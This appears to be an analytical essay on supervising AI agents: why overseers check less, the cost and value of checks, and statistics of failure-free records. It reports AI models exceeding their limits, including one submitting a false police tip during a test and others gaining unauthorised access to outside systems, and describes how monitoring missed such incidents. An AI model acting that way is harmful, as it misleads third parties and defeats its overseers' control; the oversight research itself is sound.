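Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have sharper instincts about when to intervene. In this experiment, however, frequent users of agents did no better than others. Programming skill did help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six people were beginners and seven were advanced.

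A visible failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people. Some faults were also much harder to find than others, but the difference persisted after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that. The Berlin students stayed careful for much longer after a failure. The share of hidden faults that participants fixed also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may account for some of the rise.

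People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but they also spent a larger share of their time on the fixed tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. This could look like inactivity in a log that counts clicks and keystrokes.

Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for errors in the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

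### The deployment overhang and the declining overseer

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between what agents can handle and what people let them do. If that gap exists, some withdrawal of supervision is overdue. Anthropic's evidence is that its employees intervened less and had more success, and that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The turns lengthened steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which is consistent with users gradually making use of abilities the models already had.

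Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measured how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the agent runs. The success rate is a more serious difficulty for supervision, because someone still has to find out which tasks the agent failed.

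In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skill and lost context to people who supervise AI agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents produce more text than anyone can follow, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce confident, simple summaries, which would make the next overseer less likely to pay attention. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not something anyone has observed in a deployed agent.

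Some researchers doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They argue that better explanations won't solve the problem if the overseer is too tired or unskilled to make good use of them. They propose remedies for developers and employers, including breaks and practice without AI.

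Their paper argues from other people's research, much of it about older automation or chatbots, and doesn't track anyone's ability to supervise agents over time. Skilled programmers caught more of the planted errors, which supports one step of the argument. But a two-round experiment can't show whether months of working with agents erode that skill.

The two views are compatible, because an agent can warrant more autonomy than it gets while its user becomes worse at noticing its mistakes. They differ most on how useful experienced users' interruptions are. Anthropic treats the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns as a sign of active monitoring, and says that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people who have stopped following the details will know when it matters. To find out, researchers would have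 to plant errors in the agent's work for the same users at 10 sessions and again at 750, and count how many the users stop.

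## When checking less is reasonable, and how it hides failures

Even if such a test found that users stop fewer errors after 750 sessions than after 10, it wouldn't show that they check too little. They might be saving hours of reading while missing only a few minor mistakes. Neville Moray raised this objection to complacency research in general.

### Moray's objection

In a 2000 paper, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that you can't call an operator complacent until you have worked out how much checking the job requires. Someone with several displays to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults. In Parasuraman's flight simulation, people had ten seconds to notice a malfunction that the automation had missed, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would overlook about half of these malfunctions. Whether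 that is often enough depends on how much a missed malfunction matters compared with bad steering. If the automation rarely fails, it may be right to check the gauges only occasionally.

In 2003 Moray proposed calling operators "complacent" if they check too seldom, "sceptical" if they check too often, and "eutactic" if they check about as often as they should. A researcher who counts only missed failures can't identify the sceptical operators, because that count doesn't include wasted effort.

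The objection applies to accident investigators too. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that the word is used "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the real fault may be poor design. It also reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents it reviewed, going back to 2005. The article warns that investigators may have used the term as a convenient label. The investigators also knew how each case had ended, which makes almost any skipped check look like a mistake.

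Parasuraman and Manzey accepted much of this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They reserved the word "complacency" for cases in which a person monitors an automated system less than some standard or optimal level and performance measurably suffers. In the Berlin experiments, the standard was the set of readings a student had to check to verify a diagnosis.

That answers only part of the objection, because the Berlin standard defines a complete check without showing that every diagnosis was worth one. The researchers had told the students to verify them all. A student who opened 92% of the necessary readings fell slightly short of the instructions, but might still have been checking enough by Moray's standard.

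*A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* comes closer to what Moray asked for. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and looks for the strategy with the lowest penalty. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty. This supports the idea that steady reliability leads people to monitor badly, although the result depends on the penalties the researchers assigned.

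Reliability made no difference to the best strategy, possibly because laboratory automation fails so often that even the more reliable version needs watching. Real systems can be reliable enough to change the best strategy.

### What a check is worth

A simple rule determines how much checking Moray's objection requires. Let p be the probability that a task ends in failure, d the probability that a check catches the failure, L the loss from an uncaught failure, and c the cost of a check. A check prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so it is worth making when this exceeds c.

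Suppose that checking an agent's work takes $2 of someone's time, an uncaught failure costs $5,000, and a check catches 60% of failures. If the agent fails on one task in 1,000, a check saves 0.001 × 0.6 × $5,000, or $3, on average, so the owner should check. If it fails on one task in 10,000, a check saves only $0.30, which is less than it costs. Checking breaks even at a failure rate of c/(dL), where c is the cost of a check, d is the share of failures it catches, and L is the loss from an uncaught failure. In this example, that rate is one in 1,500.

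An owner can't tell these agents apart after a handful of successes, because the worse one has a 98.0% chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure and the better one has a 99.8% chance. Leaving the worse agent unchecked wastes an average of $1 per task, while checking the better one wastes $1.70, so in this example the owner loses more by being too sceptical than by being too trusting.

The stakes matter as much as the failure rate. If an uncaught failure costs $50 instead of $5,000, the balance point moves to one in 15, and even an agent that fails on one task in 20 isn't worth checking. At $500,000 per failure, it moves to one in 150,000. So the same person can reasonably leave an agent unchecked when it sorts holiday photos, but read every line it writes when it changes a payment system.

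L should include only the loss that a check can prevent. A failure that is obvious at once and easy to undo adds little to L, even if it is annoying. A check that comes after irreversible damage helps mainly by preventing the next failure.

It also matters who bears the loss. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance describes, prefers two more specific explanations to "complacency". Some people don't perceive a risk, while others perceive it and are willing to accept it. In terms of the rule, the first group has p or L wrong, and better information could help them. The second group may know both figures and still skip the check because it takes $2 of their own time, while the $5,000 loss would come out of someone else's budget, so more evidence about the agent won't change what they do.

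### What an owner learns by checking

The rule accounts for only one benefit of a check, which is stopping a single failure. It leaves out what the owner learns about the agent by checking, and the owner loses that information when the checks stop.

Suppose an owner will give an agent 10,000 tasks and considers the two failure rates in the example equally likely. The average value of a check is then $1.65, which is less than its cost, so by the rule the owner should never check. If the owner cannot find out about failures any other way, the same reasoning will apply to every task. The table compares never checking with two other policies, using the average saving from prevented losses minus the cost of the checks.

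| Policy | If the agent fails once in 1,000 | If it fails once in 10,000 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never check | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Check all 10,000 tasks | +$10,000 | −$17,000 | −$3,500 |
| Check the first 1,000, then continue only if a failure has turned up | +$5,062 | −$2,591 | +$1,235 |

Checking everything is the worst policy on average, and a trial period is the best. Each check during the trial costs slightly more than it is likely to save. The trial is still worthwhile because the owner is nearly eight times as likely to catch a failure with the worse agent as with the better one, and can use the result to decide whether to keep checking for the other 9,000 tasks. If only a few tasks were left, the information would be of little use and the trial wouldn't be worth its cost.

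The trial has to be long, though. If the owner checks only the first 20 tasks, there is about a 99% chance of catching nothing even with the worse agent, so the owner will almost certainly stop checking whichever agent it is.

The rule also treats d as fixed. Bainbridge's argument about fading skill suggests that someone who stops checking for a year may be worse at it when they start again. An owner who plans to resume checks if the agent gets worse should allow for this.

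### Failures that nobody notices

An owner never observes the failure rate directly. A failure enters the record only if someone notices it, so each task adds a recorded failure with probability pd. If the tasks are independent, the chance of noticing no failure in n tasks is (1 − pd)^n.

At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is the one that gives such a record a 5% chance of occurring. It is approximately 3/(nd), where n is the number of tasks, d is the chance that the overseer notices a failure, and 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 300 tasks with no observed failures, an overseer who would have noticed every failure can put the upper bound at 1%. If the overseer would notice only one failure in five, the bound is 5%, and lowering it to 1% would take a total of 1,500 tasks with no observed failures. If nobody checks and failures don't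 reveal themselves, d is zero and the record provides no evidence about the failure rate, however long it gets.

People can't safely assume that their own d is close to 1. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of the hidden faults. At that detection rate, 300 clean tasks give a bound of about 2.5%. The participants were also often confident in faulty solutions, so they would probably have overestimated their own d.

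When checking falls over time, each new task adds less evidence. If no failures turn up, the bound is 3 divided by the sum of the detection probabilities of all the tasks. Say an owner reads an agent's first 100 results carefully, with a d of 0.8, and skims the next 400, with a d of 0.1, and finds no failures. The first 100 tasks add 80 to the sum and the next 400 add only 40, so the bound is 3/120, or 2.5%. Counting all 500 tasks as fully checked would give a bound of 0.6%, which is too low.

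The owner can be 95% confident that checking costs more than it saves once the bound 3/(nd) falls below the balance point c/(dL), which happens when the number of clean tasks, n, exceeds 3L/c. The detection probability d cancels out because a check that misses more failures provides less evidence but is also worth less. The owner needs 7,500 clean tasks in the example with a $5,000 loss, and 750,000 if the loss is $500,000. If the loss is $50, 75 are enough, so a few weeks of success can justify stopping when the stakes are low.

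This holds only if the owner checked past tasks as well as they would check future ones. The standard is also demanding, since the 7,500 checks would cost $15,000, as much as three failures. The table shows that an owner who only wants to keep average costs down can stop checking much earlier. But average cost is a poor guide when a single failure could bankrupt the owner or kill someone.

### Learned carelessness

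Skipping checks can also encourage people to skip more of them. Someone doesn't open a file, and because most tasks are fine, probably nothing bad happens. The minute saved is an immediate reward, so next time the person skips two files. This is the "learned carelessness" that the Berlin researchers looked for. As Reichenbach and colleagues point out, reduced effort is less likely to have bad consequences when an automated aid is more reliable, so better systems reward carelessness more consistently.

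The process becomes more dangerous when failures go unnoticed. If an agent fails on 2% of tasks and its owner notices 90% of the failures, the owner will see about 18 failures per 1,000 tasks. If the owner checks less and notices only 30%, they will see about six. The agent hasn't changed, but it now appears to fail a third as often, which gives the owner a reason to check even less.

After people start checking an automated system less, a failure can make them more careful again, but only if someone notices it or suffers from it. As the system's owner checks less, they notice fewer failures while those failures are still small, so this correction weakens as the owner needs it more. The owner may not become more careful until a failure is large enough to notice without checking.

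A railway near miss in 2015 fits the first part of this account. According to Aerossurance, a team working near Doncaster in England walked back along the track without first arranging for trains to stop, and nothing happened. So they assumed they could do the same after lunch, and that walk ended in the near miss. All of them later agreed that complacency had been a factor. One uneventful walk seems to have convinced them it was safe, although hindsight may have shaped their explanations.

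Experiments support parts of the account. In Bailey and Scerbo's study, monitoring got worse with experience. Bahner and colleagues exposed students to missed alarms during training, and those students checked more often afterwards. In Parasuraman's flight simulation, people using automation with constant reliability kept missing malfunctions, which the computer then corrected without telling them. But no group in that experiment learned of its misses as they happened, so it is unclear whether the lack of feedback mattered.

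The most direct test, the Berlin experiment with 88 students, went against the theory, because a longer run of successes led neither to significantly less checking nor to more errors. One reason may be that checking less saved the students little time. Those who had seen an early failure opened more of the necessary readings than the others, but they did not take significantly longer to accept or reject a diagnosis. Reading an agent's 2,000-line change to a program takes much longer than checking one of those diagnoses, so it is more tempting to skip.

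Learned carelessness is therefore a plausible explanation for declining supervision. There is evidence for several of its steps, but these experiments haven't shown the whole process. To test it, researchers could give two groups the same automation with the same failures, and tell only one group about each failure it missed. If the theory is right, the uninformed group should check less and less, while the informed group should start checking more again. The test would have to last weeks, and checking would have to take enough effort that people want to avoid it.

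### How long a failure can go unnoticed

A failure that nobody notices at once can go undetected for a long time. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken actions on real websites that they should not have taken. In one case, during an automated test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

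Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The model had sent it 72 days earlier. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, nine days after finding it. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

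Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal, but in this case that was partly luck. Nobody supervising the test stopped the tip, and it reached nobody only because it was marked as spam. If an investigator had read it in July, the police could have spent ten weeks on a false lead before anyone at Anthropic knew the tip existed. Late detection doesn't prove complacency, since a company can't have a person approve every step of every automated test. But during those ten weeks, anyone judging the tests by their known failures would have counted this one as free of failures.

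The same failure can also happen again during a delay. If an agent does 50 tasks a day and fails on one in 1,000, it will fail an average of 3.6 times in 72 days. An owner who sets L to the loss from a single failure will therefore underestimate the value of checking, because catching the first failure early could prevent the others.

The logs recorded the false tip from the beginning, but a log helps only when someone searches it, and a search can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the scan had left out a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The scan could not have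 found that incident, however carefully it examined the transcripts it covered.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging as a rough test of d, but with so few cases, a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

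Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic disclosed the false tip, it said it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Turning off access limits the damage a failure can do while the company finds out how many failures its monitoring would catch.

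## What a record without failures proves

Suppose an owner notices every failure, the agent and the kind of work it gets never change, and the result of one task doesn't affect the next. These conditions rarely hold in practice, but they make it possible to calculate exactly what a record without failures shows. When they don't hold, the record usually shows less.

### The rule of three

As before, the upper bound is the failure rate p that would give a clean run of n tasks only a 5% chance. Because the owner notices every failure, that chance is (1 − p)^n. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about ln 20, or 2.996, and the upper bound is about 3/n.

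This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster of their own. They gave the rule for series of more than 30 patients, because 3/n is too high for shorter series.

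| Tasks without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Approximation 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 750 | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

After 20 clean tasks, an owner still can't rule out that the agent fails on one task in seven. By the time they had run 750 sessions, Claude Code users were using full auto-approve in more than 40% of sessions. Even if nothing that mattered had gone wrong in all 750, a user still couldn't rule out a failure rate of one session in 250.

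A record of 20 clean tasks would be surprising if the agent's failure rate were above 14%. That bound isn't an estimate of the rate, which could easily be as low as one task in 1,000.

The 95% in "95% confidence" is how often the test would catch a bad agent, not the chance that a particular agent's failure rate is below the bound. That chance also depends on how many agents were bad to begin with. Suppose every agent on the market fails on exactly one task in 100, and 1,000 owners each test one on 299 tasks. About 50 of them will see no failures. All 50 can say with 95% confidence that their agent's failure rate is no higher than 1%, but any who conclude that it is probably much lower will be wrong.

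### How one failure changes the requirement

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on no more than one task in 1,000, an owner needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure. If one task fails, the owner needs a longer run, because the upper limit on the failure rate is now the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing one failure or none.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
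| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates AI systems trained by trial and error, gives the same kind of table for one of its simulated environments. In that table, showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 test runs with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two.

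These numbers apply only if the owner decided in advance how many tasks to run and how many failures to accept. Someone who keeps extending a test until the result looks good enough needs a stricter rule.

A single failure raises the number of tasks needed to support a given upper bound on the failure rate by more than half, so owners may look for a reason not to count it. If an owner blames a failure on a badly worded request and leaves it out of a record of 3,000 tasks, the calculated upper bound is one in 1,000. Counting the failure raises the bound to about one in 630.

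If the owner fixes the cause of a failure, the agent is not quite the same one that the old record describes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that running the software for a long time without seeing one seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't.

Requiring a perfect record also rejects many agents that are good enough. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks is twice as reliable as it needs to be to meet the one-in-1,000 standard, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 58,000. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. If two failures were allowed in about 6,290 tasks, the one-in-2,000 agent would pass 39% of the time.

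### The chance that the next task fails

Most owners would rather know how likely the next task is to fail. A Bayesian calculation can give this probability, but it needs a prior, the probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before any results are in.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean tasks, each rate p is weighted by (1 − p)^n, its chance of producing that record. Averaging (1 − p)^m with these weights gives the chance of m more clean tasks, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The next task therefore has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success and a 1/(n + 2) chance of failure.

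The next task therefore has a one-in-7 chance of failing after 5 successes, one in 22 after 20, and one in 752 after 750. These figures are about a third of the upper bounds because they average over all possible failure rates instead of taking one near the top of the range.

Assume that an agent is equally likely to fail at each task, and that every failure rate seemed equally plausible before anyone watched it work. After 20 clean tasks, the chance that the next 20 are also clean is 21/41, or 51%. It falls to 17% for the next 100 tasks and 2% for the next 1,000. On these assumptions, someone who watches an agent do 20 tasks and then leaves it alone for 1,000 should be almost certain that at least one will fail.

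Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the person judging it knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours, and the same relationship holds for records of other lengths.

### How the prior changes the answer

A uniform prior on an AI agent's failure rate makes two strong assumptions that few people who buy an agent believe. It implies that an untested agent will fail on half its tasks on average, and that there is only one chance in 1,000 that its failure rate is below one in 1,000.

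The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative for people who claim no knowledge, puts more weight than the uniform prior on failure rates near 0 and near 100%. After 20 successes, it gives a 2.4% chance that the next task fails, compared with 4.5% from the uniform prior, and a 71% chance that the next 20 tasks all succeed, compared with 51%. The two priors would give nearly the same estimates after thousands of tasks with some failures, but the choice matters a lot when the record is short and has no failures, and such a record can't show which prior is right.

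Real knowledge can change the answer much more. The owner in the earlier example thought the agent's failure rate was equally likely to be one in 1,000 tasks or one in 10,000. After 20 clean tasks, the chance that the next one fails is about one in 1,800, roughly 80 times lower than the uniform prior gives for the same record. The owner had nearly all of this confidence before the first task, because the 20 successes raised the probability of the lower failure rate only from 50% to 50.5%.

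Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that people should use what they know and that it is better to be "candid than conservative", partly because a deliberately cautious figure can backfire in a later calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of combining several rule-of-three bounds, which multiplies the pessimism. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an agent has done each step 300 times without a failure. The bound for each step is 1%, and adding the ten bounds gives 10% for the whole job. But if the ten failure rates added up to 10%, the chance of 3,000 clean steps would be close to zero. The correct 95% bound on the sum of the rates is about 1%.

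An overly cautious owner might keep paying for checks that the record has already made unnecessary. But a prior that is too optimistic can do more harm when failures are serious, and hardly anyone can honestly say how likely they think each possible failure rate is.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and other researchers have developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who can defend only part of a prior. The assessor makes a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this system meets its design target". Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion from the test results. This prevents the assessor from gaining confidence from an unjustified assumption.

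Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give the solution for driverless cars. Let g be the target failure rate, θ the assessor's prior confidence that the system meets it, and u the higher failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. With no failures in n tasks, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. The system either just meets the target, with probability θ, or is only slightly worse than u. A system slightly worse than u is the hardest kind of unacceptable system to detect, because it produces long clean runs more often than any other. The assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below u is then at least

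θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − u)^n].

The formula gives these requirements for being 95% confident that an agent with a target of one failure in 10,000 tasks fails less than once in 1,000 tasks.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets its target | Clean tasks needed |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The rule of three requires about 3,000 clean tasks, so good prior evidence can shorten the test by nearly three quarters, while weak prior evidence makes it longer. The two methods agree when the prior confidence is about 56%, but they don't have to, because "confidence" has a different meaning in each. Twenty clean tasks raise a prior confidence of 90% only to 90.2%.

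The saving is legitimate only if the 90% is based on evidence other than the same clean run. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how similar systems have turned out, on simulations, or on verification of simple safety mechanisms that limit what the complicated part can do. For an email agent, an engineer could check that the account it uses has no permission to delete anything. This would be good evidence that the agent won't delete anything, even before it had handled any messages, but it wouldn't show whether the agent sends embarrassing replies.

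A developer's reputation is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini applied the uniform-prior formula to development methods and found that if a method has produced four highly reliable products out of four, the next one still has a one-in-six chance of falling short. They also note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so it is unclear how much evidence the earlier products provide about the next one.

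In this method, a run without failures cannot support a claim stricter than the target, no matter how long the run is. The assessor has stated how likely the system is to meet the target but not how likely it is to do better, so the least favourable prior allows for a system that only just meets the target.

A single failure can also greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles it takes to show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles after it has already caused one. A uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the design is very safe. The conservative method requires more because the assessor has to allow for the possibility that any car meeting the target would be close to perfect, in which case a death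 is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

The method can also count an old record as partial evidence when something changes. In another example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers there. If the assessor is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death there, but if the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. An owner who gets a new version of an agent faces a similar problem, and being "fairly sure" that the new version is no worse saves less testing than one might expect.

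*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) found that the value of an old record also levels off as the record grows. In its example, 200 clean driving scenarios in the new setting gave 84.4% confidence on their own and about 89.9% when combined with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting. A longer old record would have added little, because most of the remaining doubt was about whether the two settings were alike.

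Records with failures need enough detail to be useful. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a driverless car should intervene. The software can make the mistake of braking for nothing or of failing to brake for a real danger. They found that if the record gives only the total number of mistakes, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An owner who logs "four failures" without saying what kind has the same problem.

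### Reliability too high to test

Some systems need to be so reliable that no practical test could confirm it. The most quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

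They calculated that someone with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours without a failure, about 114,000 years, before giving the system an even chance of lasting another billion. A strong prior can replace most of the testing, but then, in practice, the observer "must initially believe" the conclusion. In one of their examples, the software is required to have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing. An observer who accepts it on this evidence must have believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

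Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. They also cite a study in which about a third of the faults in large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

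In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long NASA would need to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

Engineers sometimes try to reach such levels by having several versions of a program vote on each answer. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only a few times in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of the same program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.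 Butler and Finelli point out that a test can easily miss these joint failures. Even if versions failed together once in ten million hours, far more often than the calculation assumed, they would most likely get through 100 years of testing without a joint failure. The same difficulty arises when an owner relies on one AI agent to check another, because separate clean records for the two agents don't show how often both would make the same mistake.

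Aviation software is an extreme case, but ordinary driving also sets a high standard, because deaths are rare for the distance people drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula behind the rule of three to the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

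The figure of 275 million miles applies only to a car that never kills anyone. Estimating a death rate near the human level to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't show that such cars were safe before the public started using them. A company could test faster with more cars, and 10,000 of them would cover 275 million miles in about six weeks. But that would expose the public to 10,000 cars not yet shown to be safe.

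Prior evidence also affects how many miles are needed. Zhao and colleagues show that 69 million would be enough for an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident would need 476 million, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure.

An overall death rate also leaves out how a car fails and who gets hurt. Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, argues that acceptance also depends on factors such as negligent driving and whether a car shifts risk from one group to another. For example, automated cars could match the human death rate while killing fewer passengers and more pedestrians.

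### When a short record is enough

Kalra and Paddock's result is about deaths. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so they note that a few million failure-free miles would show that a car matches human drivers on both. Butler and Finelli's argument also applies only to extremely high reliability, and they accept that tests can measure moderate failure rates.

Most work that people give to AI agents is far less demanding than flying an aircraft, so ordinary owners seldom need ultra-reliable software, which is hard to prove. If someone can tolerate an agent mislabelling one photo in ten, 29 clean tasks are enough. If a failure costs little and is easy to reverse, as in the earlier example with a $50 loss and a $2 check, the owner may be able to stop checking after 75 clean tasks.

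A system's designers can also lower the standard that the unproven part has to meet. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs to be safer than that, it must have separate protection. Supporting the 1-in-10,000 figure for the software would take about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a large but feasible test. Backups and a delay before permanent deletion similarly lower the standard for an agent, because they turn some serious failures into minor ones.

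Tests can also run much faster than the work they represent. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a day but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, a test that would take over a million years at the normal pace takes only 1.32 years. This approach suits many AI agents, since a company can run thousands of tasks in parallel overnight. But someone still has to decide whether each result is correct, which Butler and Finelli warn can take much longer than producing it. If a person needs two minutes to check each result, checking 3,000 results takes 100 hours.

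A reliability claim may not have to cover a system's whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers airliners, which might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series has made more than 62 million flights. At the start, a regulator only needs confidence in the first six months of flights by a small fleet. Each period without failures then justifies a longer prediction for a larger fleet. This works because evidence of careful design supports some probability that the software has no relevant faults. If that probability is 90%, the software has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it flies. Without such evidence, 1,000 failure-free flights would give only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures.

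### Clean records in AI testing

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) apply these calculations to AI agents. They criticise a common rule that lets an agent act without asking after ten clean approvals, because ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 25.9%. They instead calculate the threshold from the risk the operator says is acceptable, which requires 3 to 15 times as much evidence, or about 30 to 150 approvals. Their company makes the tool that applies these thresholds, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the 25.9% follows directly from the formula.

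Their tool keeps a separate record for each kind of action on each resource, and some severe kinds never qualify for automatic approval. This is sensible because editing 500 documents correctly is little evidence that an agent can safely change passwords. But dividing the record also makes it much weaker evidence. If an owner spread 750 clean actions evenly over the tool's 33 kinds of action, each kind would have about 23, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 12% instead of 0.4%.

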